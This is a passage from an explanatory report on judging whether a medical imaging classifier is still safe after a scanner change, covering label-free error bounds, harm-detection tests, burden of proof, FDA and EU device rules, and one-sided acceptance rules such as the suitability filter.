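They expect their bound to suffer less from this problem than the estimators, but this advantage depends on the bound's assumption. If the assumption holds, the bound can fail only because of an unlucky sample, whereas an estimator can fail on a particular shift no matter how many images the user collects.

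### What Rosenfeld and Garg infer from coverage

Despite the 98.9%, Rosenfeld and Garg write that a bound which holds at least as often as promised does not prove its assumption true. It suggests that the assumption is reasonable and that the bound should keep holding. They add that anyone who relies on an estimator because of its past results implicitly assumes that whatever made it work will be present next time.

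The researchers argue that the bound's assumption is simple enough for people to judge when it will fail. The domain-adversarial results support this, because the researchers had predicted that drop in coverage. A correct prediction of failure is better evidence that they understand the method than another dozen successes would be. It also lets hospital staff ask whether anything about this scanner or this network resembles the known way of failing. But a lost early sign of disease is a different way of failing, and the benchmarks have not tested it.

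### From coverage to the chance of harm

A low bound is evidence that a shift is benign only if low bounds are less common when the shift is harmful. If harmful and benign shifts passed the 12% check equally often, passing would tell the hospital nothing, however sound the mathematics. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation, makes this exact:

chance of harm after clearance = (H × f) / (H × f + (1 − H) × b)

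H is the probability that the shift is harmful, estimated before computing the bound, f is the share of harmful shifts that the check clears, and b is the share of benign shifts that it clears.

All the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 hospitals like this one receive a shift alarm, 300 of the shifts are harmful, and the check clears 40% of the 700 benign ones, or 280. If the check also wrongly clears 1.1% of the harmful shifts, the benchmark miss rate without domain-adversarial training, about 3 harmful shifts pass, and the chance of harm after clearance is 3 in 283, or about 1%. If it wrongly clears 25% of them, the miss rate with such training, the hospital sees the same 11.9%, but 75 harmful shifts pass and the chance of harm after clearance is 75 in 355, or about 21%.

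| Chance of harm before the check | 1.1% of harmful shifts cleared | 10% cleared | 25% cleared | 40% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 1% | 10% | 21% | 30% |
| 60% | 4% | 27% | 48% | 60% |

In the last column the check clears harmful and benign shifts equally often, so the chance of harm stays where it was.

The 1.1% miss rate probably understates the risk even if the benchmark record applies, because it covers benign and harmful shifts together and misses are concentrated among the harmful ones. The critic's discrepancy is normally at least zero, so the bound is rarely below the source error, and a shift that leaves the error unchanged is very unlikely to cause a miss. If all the misses fell on the 30% of shifts that are harmful, the check could wrongly clear up to 3.7% of them, and the chance of harm after clearance would be up to about 4%.

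A larger correction is necessary because some harmful shifts do not change the images. Suppose that 100 of the 300 harmful shifts are like the revised disease definition, which changes only the answers. The check clears these at the same rate as benign shifts, so it clears 40 of them. It clears 2 of the other 200. Harmful shifts now make up 42 of the 322 clearances, or 13%, and no label-free method can detect 40 of those 42. A better critic could remove at most the other two. The hospital would gain more by checking whether guidelines, referral habits or image processing had changed when the scanner did.

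A bound above 12%, which fails the check, is also weak evidence that the device has become worse. With the original inputs, 420 benign and about 297 harmful shifts fail, so failing raises the chance that a shift is harmful only from 30% to 41%.

### Reporting the lowest of several bounds

These calculations assume that the hospital computed one bound, but in practice it can compute many. The critic can take as input all the internal numbers, a few combinations of them, or only the outputs. The hospital can use the original training or ODD, set δ at 5% or 1%, and start the critic from different random values. Each choice gives a different bound, and the hospital may be tempted to report the lowest.

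A hospital that is free to choose any critic can get a low bound for any shift. If the critic copies the classifier, the discrepancy is zero and the bound is the source error plus the sampling term, a total of 9.9% here. The bound would be the same for a harmless scanner and for one that hides every tumor. Few people would use such a critic on purpose, but choosing the lowest of many bounds favors critics that nearly copy the classifier.

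Rosenfeld and Garg measured a mild form of this by lowering the validity score they required of critics. At a required score of 0.95, the average gap was 14 points and coverage was 96%. At 0.8, the gap shrank to 10 points, but coverage fell to 73%.

Suppose that m independent bounds are tried, and that each wrongly clears 5% of harmful shifts and correctly clears 40% of benign ones. The chance that at least one bound clears the shift is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m if the shift is harmful and 1 − (1 − 0.4)^m if it is benign. If the shift had a 30% chance of being harmful before any bound was tried, the results change with m as follows.

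| Bounds tried | Harmful shift passes at least one | Benign shift passes at least one | Chance of harm after reporting the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% | 7% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 15% |
| 30 | 79% | nearly 100% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% | 30% |

After 100 attempts, almost every shift passes and the chance of harm is back at 30%. Real attempts are not independent because they share the same images, so the evidence would disappear more slowly. But a reader who sees only the final 11.9% can't tell which row of the table it came from.

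The published results also went through some selection. Rosenfeld and Garg made the output version their main result after comparing it with the version that uses all the internal numbers, and the 98.9% comes from the same shifts as that comparison. The choice was sensible and openly reported, but a version picked because it did well on some data will tend to do a little worse on new data. The later reruns don't settle whether this one does, because they mostly used the same collections of data.

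If the assumption behind at least one of several bounds holds, the highest of them is valid at the original δ without correction, so it is safe to report. Rosenfeld and Garg take the highest within their method by keeping the critic with the largest discrepancy, and Mishra and Liu likewise kept the largest of 30. Reporting the highest bound also means that fewer benign shifts pass.

A hospital that insists on using the lowest of five bounds could divide the 5% risk of error among them, calculating each at 1%. Its own bound would then be 12.4%, which is too high to pass. This correction covers only sampling error, not false assumptions. Five passing results are also not five independent pieces of evidence, because the original bound and ODD both assume that one labeling rule is correct on the old scanner and the new one. If a guideline has changed, both are wrong.

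## Who has to prove what: the burden of proof in tests and in device law

A bound of 11.9% leaves some doubt about the new scanner, and the hospital has to act before it has the labels to resolve that doubt. Until then, the device stays in use if the default is to continue until somebody shows harm, but not if the default is to stop until somebody shows that the device still works well enough. Every statistical test has such a default, and so do the laws on medical devices.

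### Presuming safety or presuming harm

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. The tester limits the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, often to 5%. This limit does not apply to the probability of keeping a false one, which can be 50% or 90% when data are scarce. The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines which mistake the tester limits.

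The hospital could test its 12% limit in two ways:

- It could presume safety, with the null hypothesis that the target error is at most 12%. Rejecting this raises an alarm, and the 5% limits false alarms.
- It could presume harm, with the null hypothesis that the target error is at least 12%. Rejecting this clears the device, and the 5% limits false clearances.

Suppose the hospital had correct answers for 500 randomly chosen images from the new scanner. At an error rate of exactly 12%, it would expect 60 mistakes. A test whose null hypothesis is that the device is safe raises an alarm at 73 or more mistakes, and a test whose null hypothesis is that it is harmful clears the device at 47 or fewer. From 48 to 72 mistakes, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the device stays in use if the default is safety but not if the default is harm.

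| True error on the new scanner | Test presuming safety raises an alarm | Test presuming harm clears the device |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | almost never | 89% of the time |
| 10% | almost never | 36% |
| 13% | 16% | 1% |
| 16% | 82% | almost never |

At an error rate of 13%, the device is over the limit, but the test that presumes safety raises no alarm 84% of the time. At 10%, the device is within the limit, but the test that presumes harm fails to clear it 64% of the time. More labels make both failures less common. With no labels, the first test never raises an alarm and the second never clears a device.

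When a label-free upper bound on error is compared with the threshold, the device is presumed harmful unless the bound is low enough. This presumption is a strength of the method, but the 5% limit on false clearances holds only if the assumption about the labels is true. In Pouget and colleagues' suitability filter, the classifier is also presumed unsuitable until the data show otherwise.

### Detectors that presume no harm

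Several other methods try to raise an alarm for harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. These harm detectors presume safety.

The clearest example uses labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, start from the null hypothesis

target error ≤ source error + tolerance

The user chooses the tolerance. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the source error once, from the labeled source data, and updates a lower confidence limit for the target error whenever new labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

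lower limit for target error > upper limit for source error + tolerance

An ordinary confidence limit doesn't work here, because the hospital would check it after every batch, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a textbook limit with a 10% error rate was wrong far more than 10% of the time under continuous checking. They instead use confidence sequences, which hold at all times at once with the stated probability. If the shift is benign, the probability that the detector ever raises an alarm is at most δ, even over years. The method allows the target data to keep drifting and requires no assumption about the type of shift.

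One test of the detector, with a tolerance of 10%, used handwritten digits that had been blurred, moved sideways or crossed with zigzag lines. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the classifier, though it looks like the mildest change to a human. A second test added fog to small photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

Presuming safety can keep a device in use when its error exceeds the tolerance, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this. Suppose the hospital measured a source error of 8% on its 20,000 images and set the tolerance at 4 points. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limit for the source error is about 8.4%, so the alarm requires a target error above 12.4%. A classifier that is wrong 12.2% of the time would probably stay in use however many labels arrived. The method also works with a fixed limit such as 12%, which avoids this problem.

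Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the labels with a second model that predicts how wrong the classifier is on each case. It works in three steps:

1. They train the second model on labeled cases for which the classifier's error is known.
2. On other labeled cases, they look for a cut-off on the predicted error that separates cases with high true error from the rest. At most a fifth of the cases above the cut-off may be there wrongly.
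3. After deployment, they track the share of new cases above the cut-off, and raise an alarm if it has risen by more than the tolerance and an allowance for chance.

The second model can be poor at predicting the size of an error, as long as it mostly ranks the worst cases highest. Its predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in errors in most tests, but the method still worked better than averaging the predicted errors.

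The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with a low true error but a high predicted error do not become more common in the new data. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption using the labels and found that it held about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms and does not ensure that the method will detect a harmful shift.

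In the paper's most realistic test, a classifier was trained in each US state to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The detector caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On artificial shifts, it caught 83%, with 11% of alarms false.

The other two detectors also use disagreement, but they raise an alarm when it is large, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg's bound allows a clearance when it is small. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, which trains up to five classifiers in sequence to agree with the source labels and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new cases. Each classifier tries to disagree only on the new cases where all the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed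 classifier. Agreement with the source labels takes priority, because the training weights make disagreement on all the new cases together count for less than one source case. The method then repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh source cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement on the new cases is higher than in 95% of those repetitions.

The Detectron's null hypothesis is that the source and target inputs come from the same distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues define harm as a change that may weaken the classifier, but the test has no limit on the error rate and no tolerance.

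*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed for hospitals that can't keep the source data next to the device, for instance for privacy reasons. The last layer of the network produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. D3M draws many sets of answers from that range, records how often each set differs from the classifier's main answers, and keeps the highest rate. It does this many times on source data before deployment and stores only the resulting rates. After deployment, it repeats the procedure on new cases and compares the result with the stored rates.

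Both groups tested their methods on the same three shifts, all of which make classifiers worse. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

| Shift | Method | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, other hospitals | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs, newly collected set | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
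| | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumor slides, other hospitals | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The comparison favors D3M because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it false alarms in 10% of cases, while Ginsberg and colleagues, whose results they reprinted alongside, allowed only 5%. D3M's rates also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on 50 heart patients.

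The tumor slides differ in staining and in how each hospital captured the images, so they come closest to showing the effect of a new scanner. Both methods nearly always reacted to them, which is good evidence that disagreement can detect a harmful change of equipment when the change is easy to see.

Nguyen and colleagues also used records from general internal medicine wards to predict death within 14 days. A classifier trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while other methods raised them more often. When the classifier was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested on groups with a growing share of older patients, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods raised alarms. Hospital records are closer to medical practice than photographs are, but both results involve changes in the patients, so they don't show how D3M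 behaves when a guideline or a scanner changes what the findings mean.

### What it means when no alarm sounds

If a hospital runs one of these detectors on its new images and gets no alarm, that result is much weaker evidence that the shift is benign than it seems.

During a benign shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's detector keeps running without ever reporting that the device is safe, and it does the same during a harmful shift it hasn't yet caught. Detectors for single batches do return a result, but "no alarm" can mean either that the shift is benign or that there were too few cases to detect harm. With ten heart patients, the Detectron missed the harmful shift 76% of the time. A hospital that wanted to avoid an alarm could therefore test only ten images.

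The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a shift is harmless, as the earlier illustration of 1,000 hospitals shows. In 300 of them the shift is harmful. A detector that catches 48% of harmful shifts and almost never raises an alarm on benign ones leaves 156 harmful and 700 benign shifts without an alarm. The chance of harm after no alarm is therefore 156 in 856, or 18%, down from 30%. If 100 of the 300 harmful shifts changed only the correct answers, as the revised disease definition did, the detector would miss all of those and the chance of harm after no alarm would be 23%. Under the same mix, the chance of harm after passing the 12% check with a label-free bound was 13%.

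Nguyen and colleagues prove their detection guarantees assuming that the correct answer for each input stays the same. They also prove that some harmful shifts escape detection even under this assumption. A shift can increase the disagreement of one alternative classifier without raising the highest disagreement that any alternative reaches. D3M then detects the harm only about as often as it raises false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a well-trained classifier makes such shifts less likely.

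The Detectron can also raise false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues ran it on health survey data with 2,000 new cases. It caught 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their own detector caught 40%, and 2% of its alarms were false. On samples of 100 cases with no shift, the Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs (66%), against an intended 5%. The gap is so large that the set-up may not have suited the Detectron, and the team that ran the test had a rival method. Even so, frequent false alarms don't show that a model is safe when the Detectron raises no alarm.

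The Detectron can find evidence of a shift, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety. This is easy to overlook, and Ginsberg and colleagues do so in their ethics statement when they imagine the Detectron finding a model safe to deploy in two hospitals but not in a third. They also warn that the Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the deployed classifier comes from too limited a class of models, and that users shouldn't trust such systems blindly.

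### Arguments about who should carry the burden

Neither a low bound nor a quiet detector settles the matter, so somebody has to decide who must produce better evidence. The argument for placing the burden on whoever wants to keep using the device starts with its authorization, which the manufacturer obtained by testing it on certain patients and machines. An alarm shows that the current images differ from the hospital's source images, so the old results may no longer apply. Whoever wants to continue would then only have to provide the kind of evidence the manufacturer had to provide in the first place.

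The reply is that an alarm may show very little, as in Badea and colleagues' tests, and that a regulator has already judged the device good enough. How much an alarm weakens the original evidence depends on what that evidence covered. Suppose a new scanner sets off the alarm. If the manufacturer tested the device on that model and lists it in the instructions, the alarm means only that this hospital hadn't used one before. If the model isn't listed, the authorization never covered it, and the hospital has no evidence for this use, with or without an alarm.

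A second argument for the burden is that patients bear the risk. They usually don't know which software read their X-ray and can't opt out. But they also lose if the hospital withdraws a good device, such as the one that raised cancer detection in Kelly and colleagues' simulations. Ginsberg and colleagues make the same point about their own test, since patients may get worse care at a hospital where the result counts against deployment. So the risk to patients doesn't always favor stopping, but it does favor keeping the decision away from people who gain from continued use and don't suffer from the errors. The manufacturer earns fees from the device and the hospital saves reading time, so both have a reason to interpret doubt in the device's favor.

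The strongest argument for making the people who could collect labels prove that the device still works is that it gives them a reason to get the labels quickly. If the device stays in use until somebody proves harm, they do best by not collecting labels, because nobody can prove harm without them. This holds even if most alarms are false. The manufacturer is usually in the better position to collect labels, because it can pay for expert readings across many hospitals that bought the same scanner, though it needs their images and records.

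Too heavy a burden of proof also gives hospitals a reason to weaken their monitoring. A hospital that must re-validate its classifier after every alarm will soon make its monitor less sensitive or switch it off. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association asked for monitoring that isn't "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and noted that hospitals differ in what they can manage. A small clinic with no data scientist would probably give up the device rather than run a study.

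One solution is to assign the burden of proof based on events instead of p-values. A new scanner model, a revised guideline or a new group of patients is a known event that could plausibly change the device's errors, and nobody can avoid it by adjusting a monitor. If an alarm occurred without such an event, the first step would be to look for the cause. The digital pathology guide already follows this approach by treating a new scanner model as a major change.

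### Grading the burden by risk

How much proof to demand should depend on what the hospital could lose by continuing and by stopping. Let G be the number of extra sick patients, per 100, whom the device helps find if the shift is benign, compared with not using it. Let L be the number of extra sick patients missed, compared with not using it, if the shift is harmful. Continuing is better than suspending if the chance of harm is below

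G / (G + L)

This ignores false alarms and costs, which a hospital could add. The figures below are invented.

| How the hospital uses the device | G | L | Continue if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a radiologist who reads every image | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Replacement for one of two human readers | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Sole reader that clears images as normal | 2 | 30 | 6% |

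If the chance of harm after the alarm were 30%, the adviser could stay in use while the hospital investigated, but the replacement reader could not. If a harm detector found no harm, the replacement reader's chance of harm would still be too high, at 18% to 23%. A passing label-free bound would lower it to 13%, which is low enough. Neither result would be enough for the sole reader, so the hospital would need labels or a radiologist.

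The 13% concerned shifts that push total error above 12%, but this table is about missed patients. Total error is a poor measure of misses, so the second row would justify continuing only if the hospital had a bound on misses. The hospital should write down G and L before seeing its bound, because otherwise it could choose numbers that allow it to continue.

### American rules

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a device, the manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective or, for most devices, substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After authorization, the burden of proof shifts to whoever challenges the device. To order a recall, FDA must find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death, and a data-shift alarm alone is far from enough to support that finding.

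Hospitals and manufacturers have different reporting duties after a device is authorized. When a device may have caused a death or serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer within ten working days, and must also report deaths to FDA in that time. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to FDA, usually within 30 days. Both duties begin when somebody learns of an event, so if the classifier misses a tumor, neither begins until a later diagnosis reveals the mistake.

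FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers what manufacturers should put in their applications. It recommends a plan for monitoring the device after release, including changes in patients and inputs that could affect performance. It gives no criteria for using a label-free bound to show that performance is still good. FDA published the draft for comment, not for implementation, and any final version would be on its website. Even when final, guidance of this kind doesn't bind manufacturers.

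FDA finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer can use such a plan to get advance approval for specific changes to its software, such as retraining it for a new type of scanner. The plan describes the changes, their benefits and risks, and the tests and acceptance criteria each new version must meet before release. FDA thus presumes harm when the manufacturer changes the software. The plan doesn't apply when a hospital changes the scanner and the software stays the same, although the risk to patients may be just as large.

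FDA asked for advice on this second situation in its September 2025 *Request For Public Comment*, which is about how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use. FDA states that the request is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, quotes FDA's interest in ways of finding performance drift, "such as detecting changes in input and output". Both kinds of change can be detected without labels, so FDA does mention label-free evidence, but as a way to raise a question about the device, not to answer it. The topics also include "monitoring triggers and response protocols", according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and human expert review, which is one source of labels, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and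 Manage Performance*. Comments were due by December 1, 2025.

On August 18, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. The invented classifier isn't one, so the paper matters here only as a sign of how FDA is thinking. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper and notes that it is not guidance. According to the National Law Review (2026), FDA proposes to scale its demands, including monitoring after release, to the device's clinical significance and how independently it acts. That resembles the grading in the table above. The National Law Review article lists performance drift, fabricated outputs and adverse events among the things to monitor, but it gives no method for bounding errors without labels. FDA set October 19, 2026 as the deadline for comments.

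The paper is more definite about who must prove what before release. It discusses letting a company that builds a general AI model file information about the model with FDA, so that device makers can refer to that information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

### European rules

Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime, and to act if the data show a need. Article 84 requires a written plan for this. The regulation doesn't specify whether the data must include correct answers, so a label-free bound could be part of the file, but nothing suggests that it would be sufficient.

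Article 88, on trend reporting, resembles a harm detector. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and lead to unacceptable risks. It must specify the expected frequency and the statistical method in advance. An "incident" includes a deterioration in the device's performance. Under this article, the expected rate is presumed to apply until the count is significantly higher, but a missed diagnosis can be counted only after someone finds it, which may take years for the new scanner. Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report each serious incident.

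The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment, as most diagnostic software does. The Act calls the manufacturer the provider and the hospital the deployer.

Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers, to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Device makers can build this into the monitoring they already do. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

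Article 26(5) is the rule closest to the hospital's decision. It requires the deployer, here the hospital, to monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If the hospital has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The hospital may therefore keep using the device without proving anything until it has such a reason, and must then stop even if nobody has shown that the device causes harm.

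The Act doesn't say whether a data-shift alarm is such a reason. An alarm with no known cause probably isn't, because many alarms are benign. An alarm together with a new scanner and a jump in the share of flagged patients is much closer to one. A hospital might cite a low label-free bound to argue that it has no reason to suspect a risk, but the Act doesn't mention such evidence. The argument would fail if the hospital knew that the disease definition had changed. Article 26(4) also requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and a hospital that buys a new scanner controls its images.

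These duties don't apply to devices yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. A device already in use when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A new scanner at one hospital doesn't change the design of the software, so an older classifier could stay outside Article 26(5) for years. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 removing medical devices from the part of the Act that applies these articles directly.

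| Text | Status | Who has the duty | Evidence without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI device software, 2025 | Issued as a draft | Manufacturer | Input changes are something to monitor |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding | Manufacturer that changes its software | No role set out for error bounds |
| FDA request for comment, 2025 | Discussion only | Nobody | Mentioned as a way to detect drift |
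| FDA paper on generative AI, 2026 | Discussion only | Nobody | Drift monitoring discussed |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Articles 83–88 | In force | Manufacturer | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 72 | For devices, from August 2028 | Manufacturer | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | For devices, from August 2028 | Hospital | Not mentioned |

### A comparison with bank models

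Bank supervisors have had to decide whether a cautious calculation still needs to be checked. Banks use models to price loans and set aside capital, and may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, because a loan can take that long to default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that asks banks to validate their models. The guidance's reasoning is useful here even if the supervisors have since changed the rules for banks.

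The guidance accepts that cautious estimates are generally sensible but warns banks against relying on them in place of validation. An extreme value from a model's distribution of outcomes may not be cautious if the distribution is wrong, and assumptions that were cautious at first may not stay so. A bank that claims to be conservative should therefore define and measure how conservative it is, for example with a sensitivity analysis, and shouldn't use caution as an excuse for not improving the model.

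The warning applies to the hospital's 11.9%, which allows for sampling error but not for a false assumption about the labels. The guidance calls for measurements like the discrepancy at which the clearance becomes wrong, which is 0.04 in the hospital's case.

Under the guidance, a bank that has too few data to validate a model before using it should document the gap, tell the people who use the results, and limit the uncertainty with other controls. The guidance singles out new models and existing models in new applications, and a classifier on a new scanner is an example of the second. The bank can therefore use a cautious estimate alongside a model that hasn't been validated, but it still has to validate the model.

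A bank can also hold extra capital to absorb its losses if the model is wrong, but no reserve can make up for a missed cancer. A hospital's nearest equivalent is to have a radiologist read the images that the classifier passed as normal, which would also give the hospital its first labels from the new scanner.

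## Writing a one-sided acceptance rule

A hospital that keeps using a classifier nobody has validated on the new scanner needs a rule for what a figure such as 11.9% permits, and it needs the rule before anyone computes the figure. With U for the label-free upper bound and T for the acceptance threshold, the rule in its shortest form is

accept the shift as benign if U ≤ T; otherwise record "not shown"

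The hospital fixes T beforehand, here at 0.12. The rule can clear the device, but it can't condemn it.

### Why the rule has one side

A bound of 0.15 is compatible with a true error of 15% or 8%. A small sample alone can push the bound over the threshold, so a high bound means only that the hospital has not shown the shift to be benign.

To show harm, the hospital would need a lower bound on the target error above 12%, and the critic method can't produce one. Running the method in reverse would mean searching for the rule with the smallest disagreement discrepancy and assuming that the discrepancy of the true labels is no smaller. But a critic that copies the classifier has a discrepancy of zero, so the smallest discrepancy is at most zero, and the lower bound can never exceed the source error of 8%. Evidence of harm has to come from labels, a harm detector with its own assumptions, or facts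 such as a revised guideline.

Drug trials use one-sided rules for a similar reason. A non-inferiority trial compares a new drug with an established one, usually because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In the test described in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which covers drugs and biological products but not devices, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the established one by a margin M or more. Researchers reject it if the upper confidence limit for the difference is below M. FDA explains that these studies were once called clinical equivalence trials, but that the interest is one-sided because it is not a concern if the new drug is better. Similarly, the hospital has no reason to withdraw a classifier whose error falls to 5% on the new scanner.

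An equivalence test suits other questions, where a difference in either direction is a problem. It uses two one-sided tests to limit the difference in both directions. Pouget and colleagues suggest one for checking fairness between groups of patients.

A device can pass a one-sided rule even if its error has risen. FDA illustrates a trial result in which a drug is non-inferior but also demonstrably worse than the old one, because the whole confidence interval lies between zero and the margin. Similarly, an error of 10% on the new scanner would be within the hospital's 12% limit but would mean 400 more mistakes per 20,000 images than before. The hospital's records should therefore describe an accepted shift as "within the limit", not "no effect".

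The hospital must also specify what staff should do when the result is "not shown". If they treat it as "nothing found" and carry on as before, both results lead to the same action and the rule is useless. But the response shouldn't presume that the device has failed, since a bound above the threshold is only weak evidence of harm.

### The suitability filter, step by step

Pouget and colleagues built a complete label-free rule of this kind, called the suitability filter, which limits the fall in accuracy from the source data to the target data.

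1. For every image, the filter computes 12 numbers, called signals, from the classifier's output. They include the highest probability the classifier gives to any class and the gap between its two highest raw scores. A raw score is the number that the classifier converts into a probability.
2. On labeled source images that nobody used for training or testing, the filter fits a logistic regression that predicts from the signals whether the classifier's answer is right. The result is the correctness estimator.
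3. The estimator then gives each remaining source image and each target image a probability that the classifier is right. The average over a set of images is the estimated accuracy on that set.
4. A non-inferiority test compares the two averages. Its null hypothesis is that the target average is lower than the source average by more than the margin m.
5. If the test rejects the null hypothesis at the chosen level, usually 5%, the filter returns SUITABLE. Otherwise it returns INCONCLUSIVE, which covers both a device that has become too inaccurate and a sample that is too small.

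Suppose the hospital uses 10,000 of its 20,000 labeled images to fit the estimator. The average is 92% on the other 10,000 and 91% on the 20,000 images from the new scanner, and the hospital accepts a fall of at most 3 points. The test divides the distance to the margin by its standard error. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, this gives

t = (0.91 + 0.03 − 0.92) / 0.0018 ≈ 11

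A test statistic above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level, and this one is far above that, so the filter returns SUITABLE. But the standard error covers only how much the averages would vary from one sample of images to another. It doesn't include error in the estimator itself.

### What the experiments showed

The largest test used FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images that a classifier sorts into 62 types of building and land use. The images come from different years and parts of the world, so the shifts are real. Pouget and colleagues combined 46 sets of target images with many choices of source data and three trained classifiers, which gave nearly 29,000 experiments. They set the margin to zero and the significance level to 5%. Accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points in about 8,400 experiments, and the filter returned SUITABLE in none of them.

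The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable cases that the filter passes, which for the hospital is the rate of false clearance. It was 2.7% on satellite images from the same years as the training data and 1.8% on later ones. On microscope images of cells, it was 0% for the experimental batches used in training and 3.1% for new batches. On online comments, it was 0.2%. All of these rates are below the intended 5%.

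The results are good, but the hospital's question is harder. The 29,000 experiments reuse the same 46 sets of images, some of which overlap, so they are far from independent. The false positive rates are averages over all unsuitable cases, including those where accuracy collapsed, and the few wrong verdicts were mostly close to the margin. The classifiers were also right on only about 34% to 68% of the satellite images, compared with 92% for the X-ray classifier.

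The most important difference is the filter's margin of zero, which means it passes a classifier only if the classifier seems to do better on the target data than on the source data. The filter passed more than 80% of the cases in which accuracy had risen by over 3 points, but it would rarely pass one in which accuracy was unchanged. A hospital using this rule would hardly ever keep its device, so it would choose a positive margin.

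A positive margin makes the estimator's mistakes more dangerous. Pouget and colleagues found that the estimator often overstated accuracy on the target data, and that the overstatement grew as accuracy fell, though more slowly than the fall itself. Suppose the estimator detects only half of every loss. With a margin of zero, a 5-point loss is estimated at 2.5 points and still fails the filter. With a margin of 3 points, the same loss passes, as does every loss up to 6 points. In a separate test with a margin of 5 points, the researchers found too many false positives, which they attributed to the estimator's miscalibration on the target data.

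The choice of signals also affects how often a filter passes unsuitable cases. Pouget and colleagues tested 12 versions of the estimator that each used only one signal. On the later satellite images, ten had false positive rates below 3%, but the version that used the average raw score passed 45% of unsuitable cases, and the one that used the spread of the raw scores passed 81%. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to those two estimators being poorly calibrated on source data, but some of the ten good versions were calibrated just as poorly. Running the whole filter on labeled images from the earlier years gave a better warning, because the two bad versions had false positive rates of 11% and 17% even there. A hospital could run the same check on labeled subgroups of its old images before it relies on a filter.

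### How the filter can clear a harmful shift

The 5% limit on false positives holds only if the estimator is calibrated on the target data, or if the user knows how far off it is there. Pouget and colleagues prove the guarantee under that condition and state that no guarantee is possible without it.

In the hospital's case, the estimated accuracy on the new scanner was 91%. If the true accuracy is 86%, the classifier has lost 6 points, twice what the margin allows, and its 14% error exceeds the 12% threshold. Because the estimate is then 5 points too high, the filter measures a fall of only 1 point and returns SUITABLE. With more images, it would return the same wrong result with an even higher t.

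The paper includes a correction. Let Δ be the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, in points. Then

corrected margin = m + Δ(source) − Δ(target)

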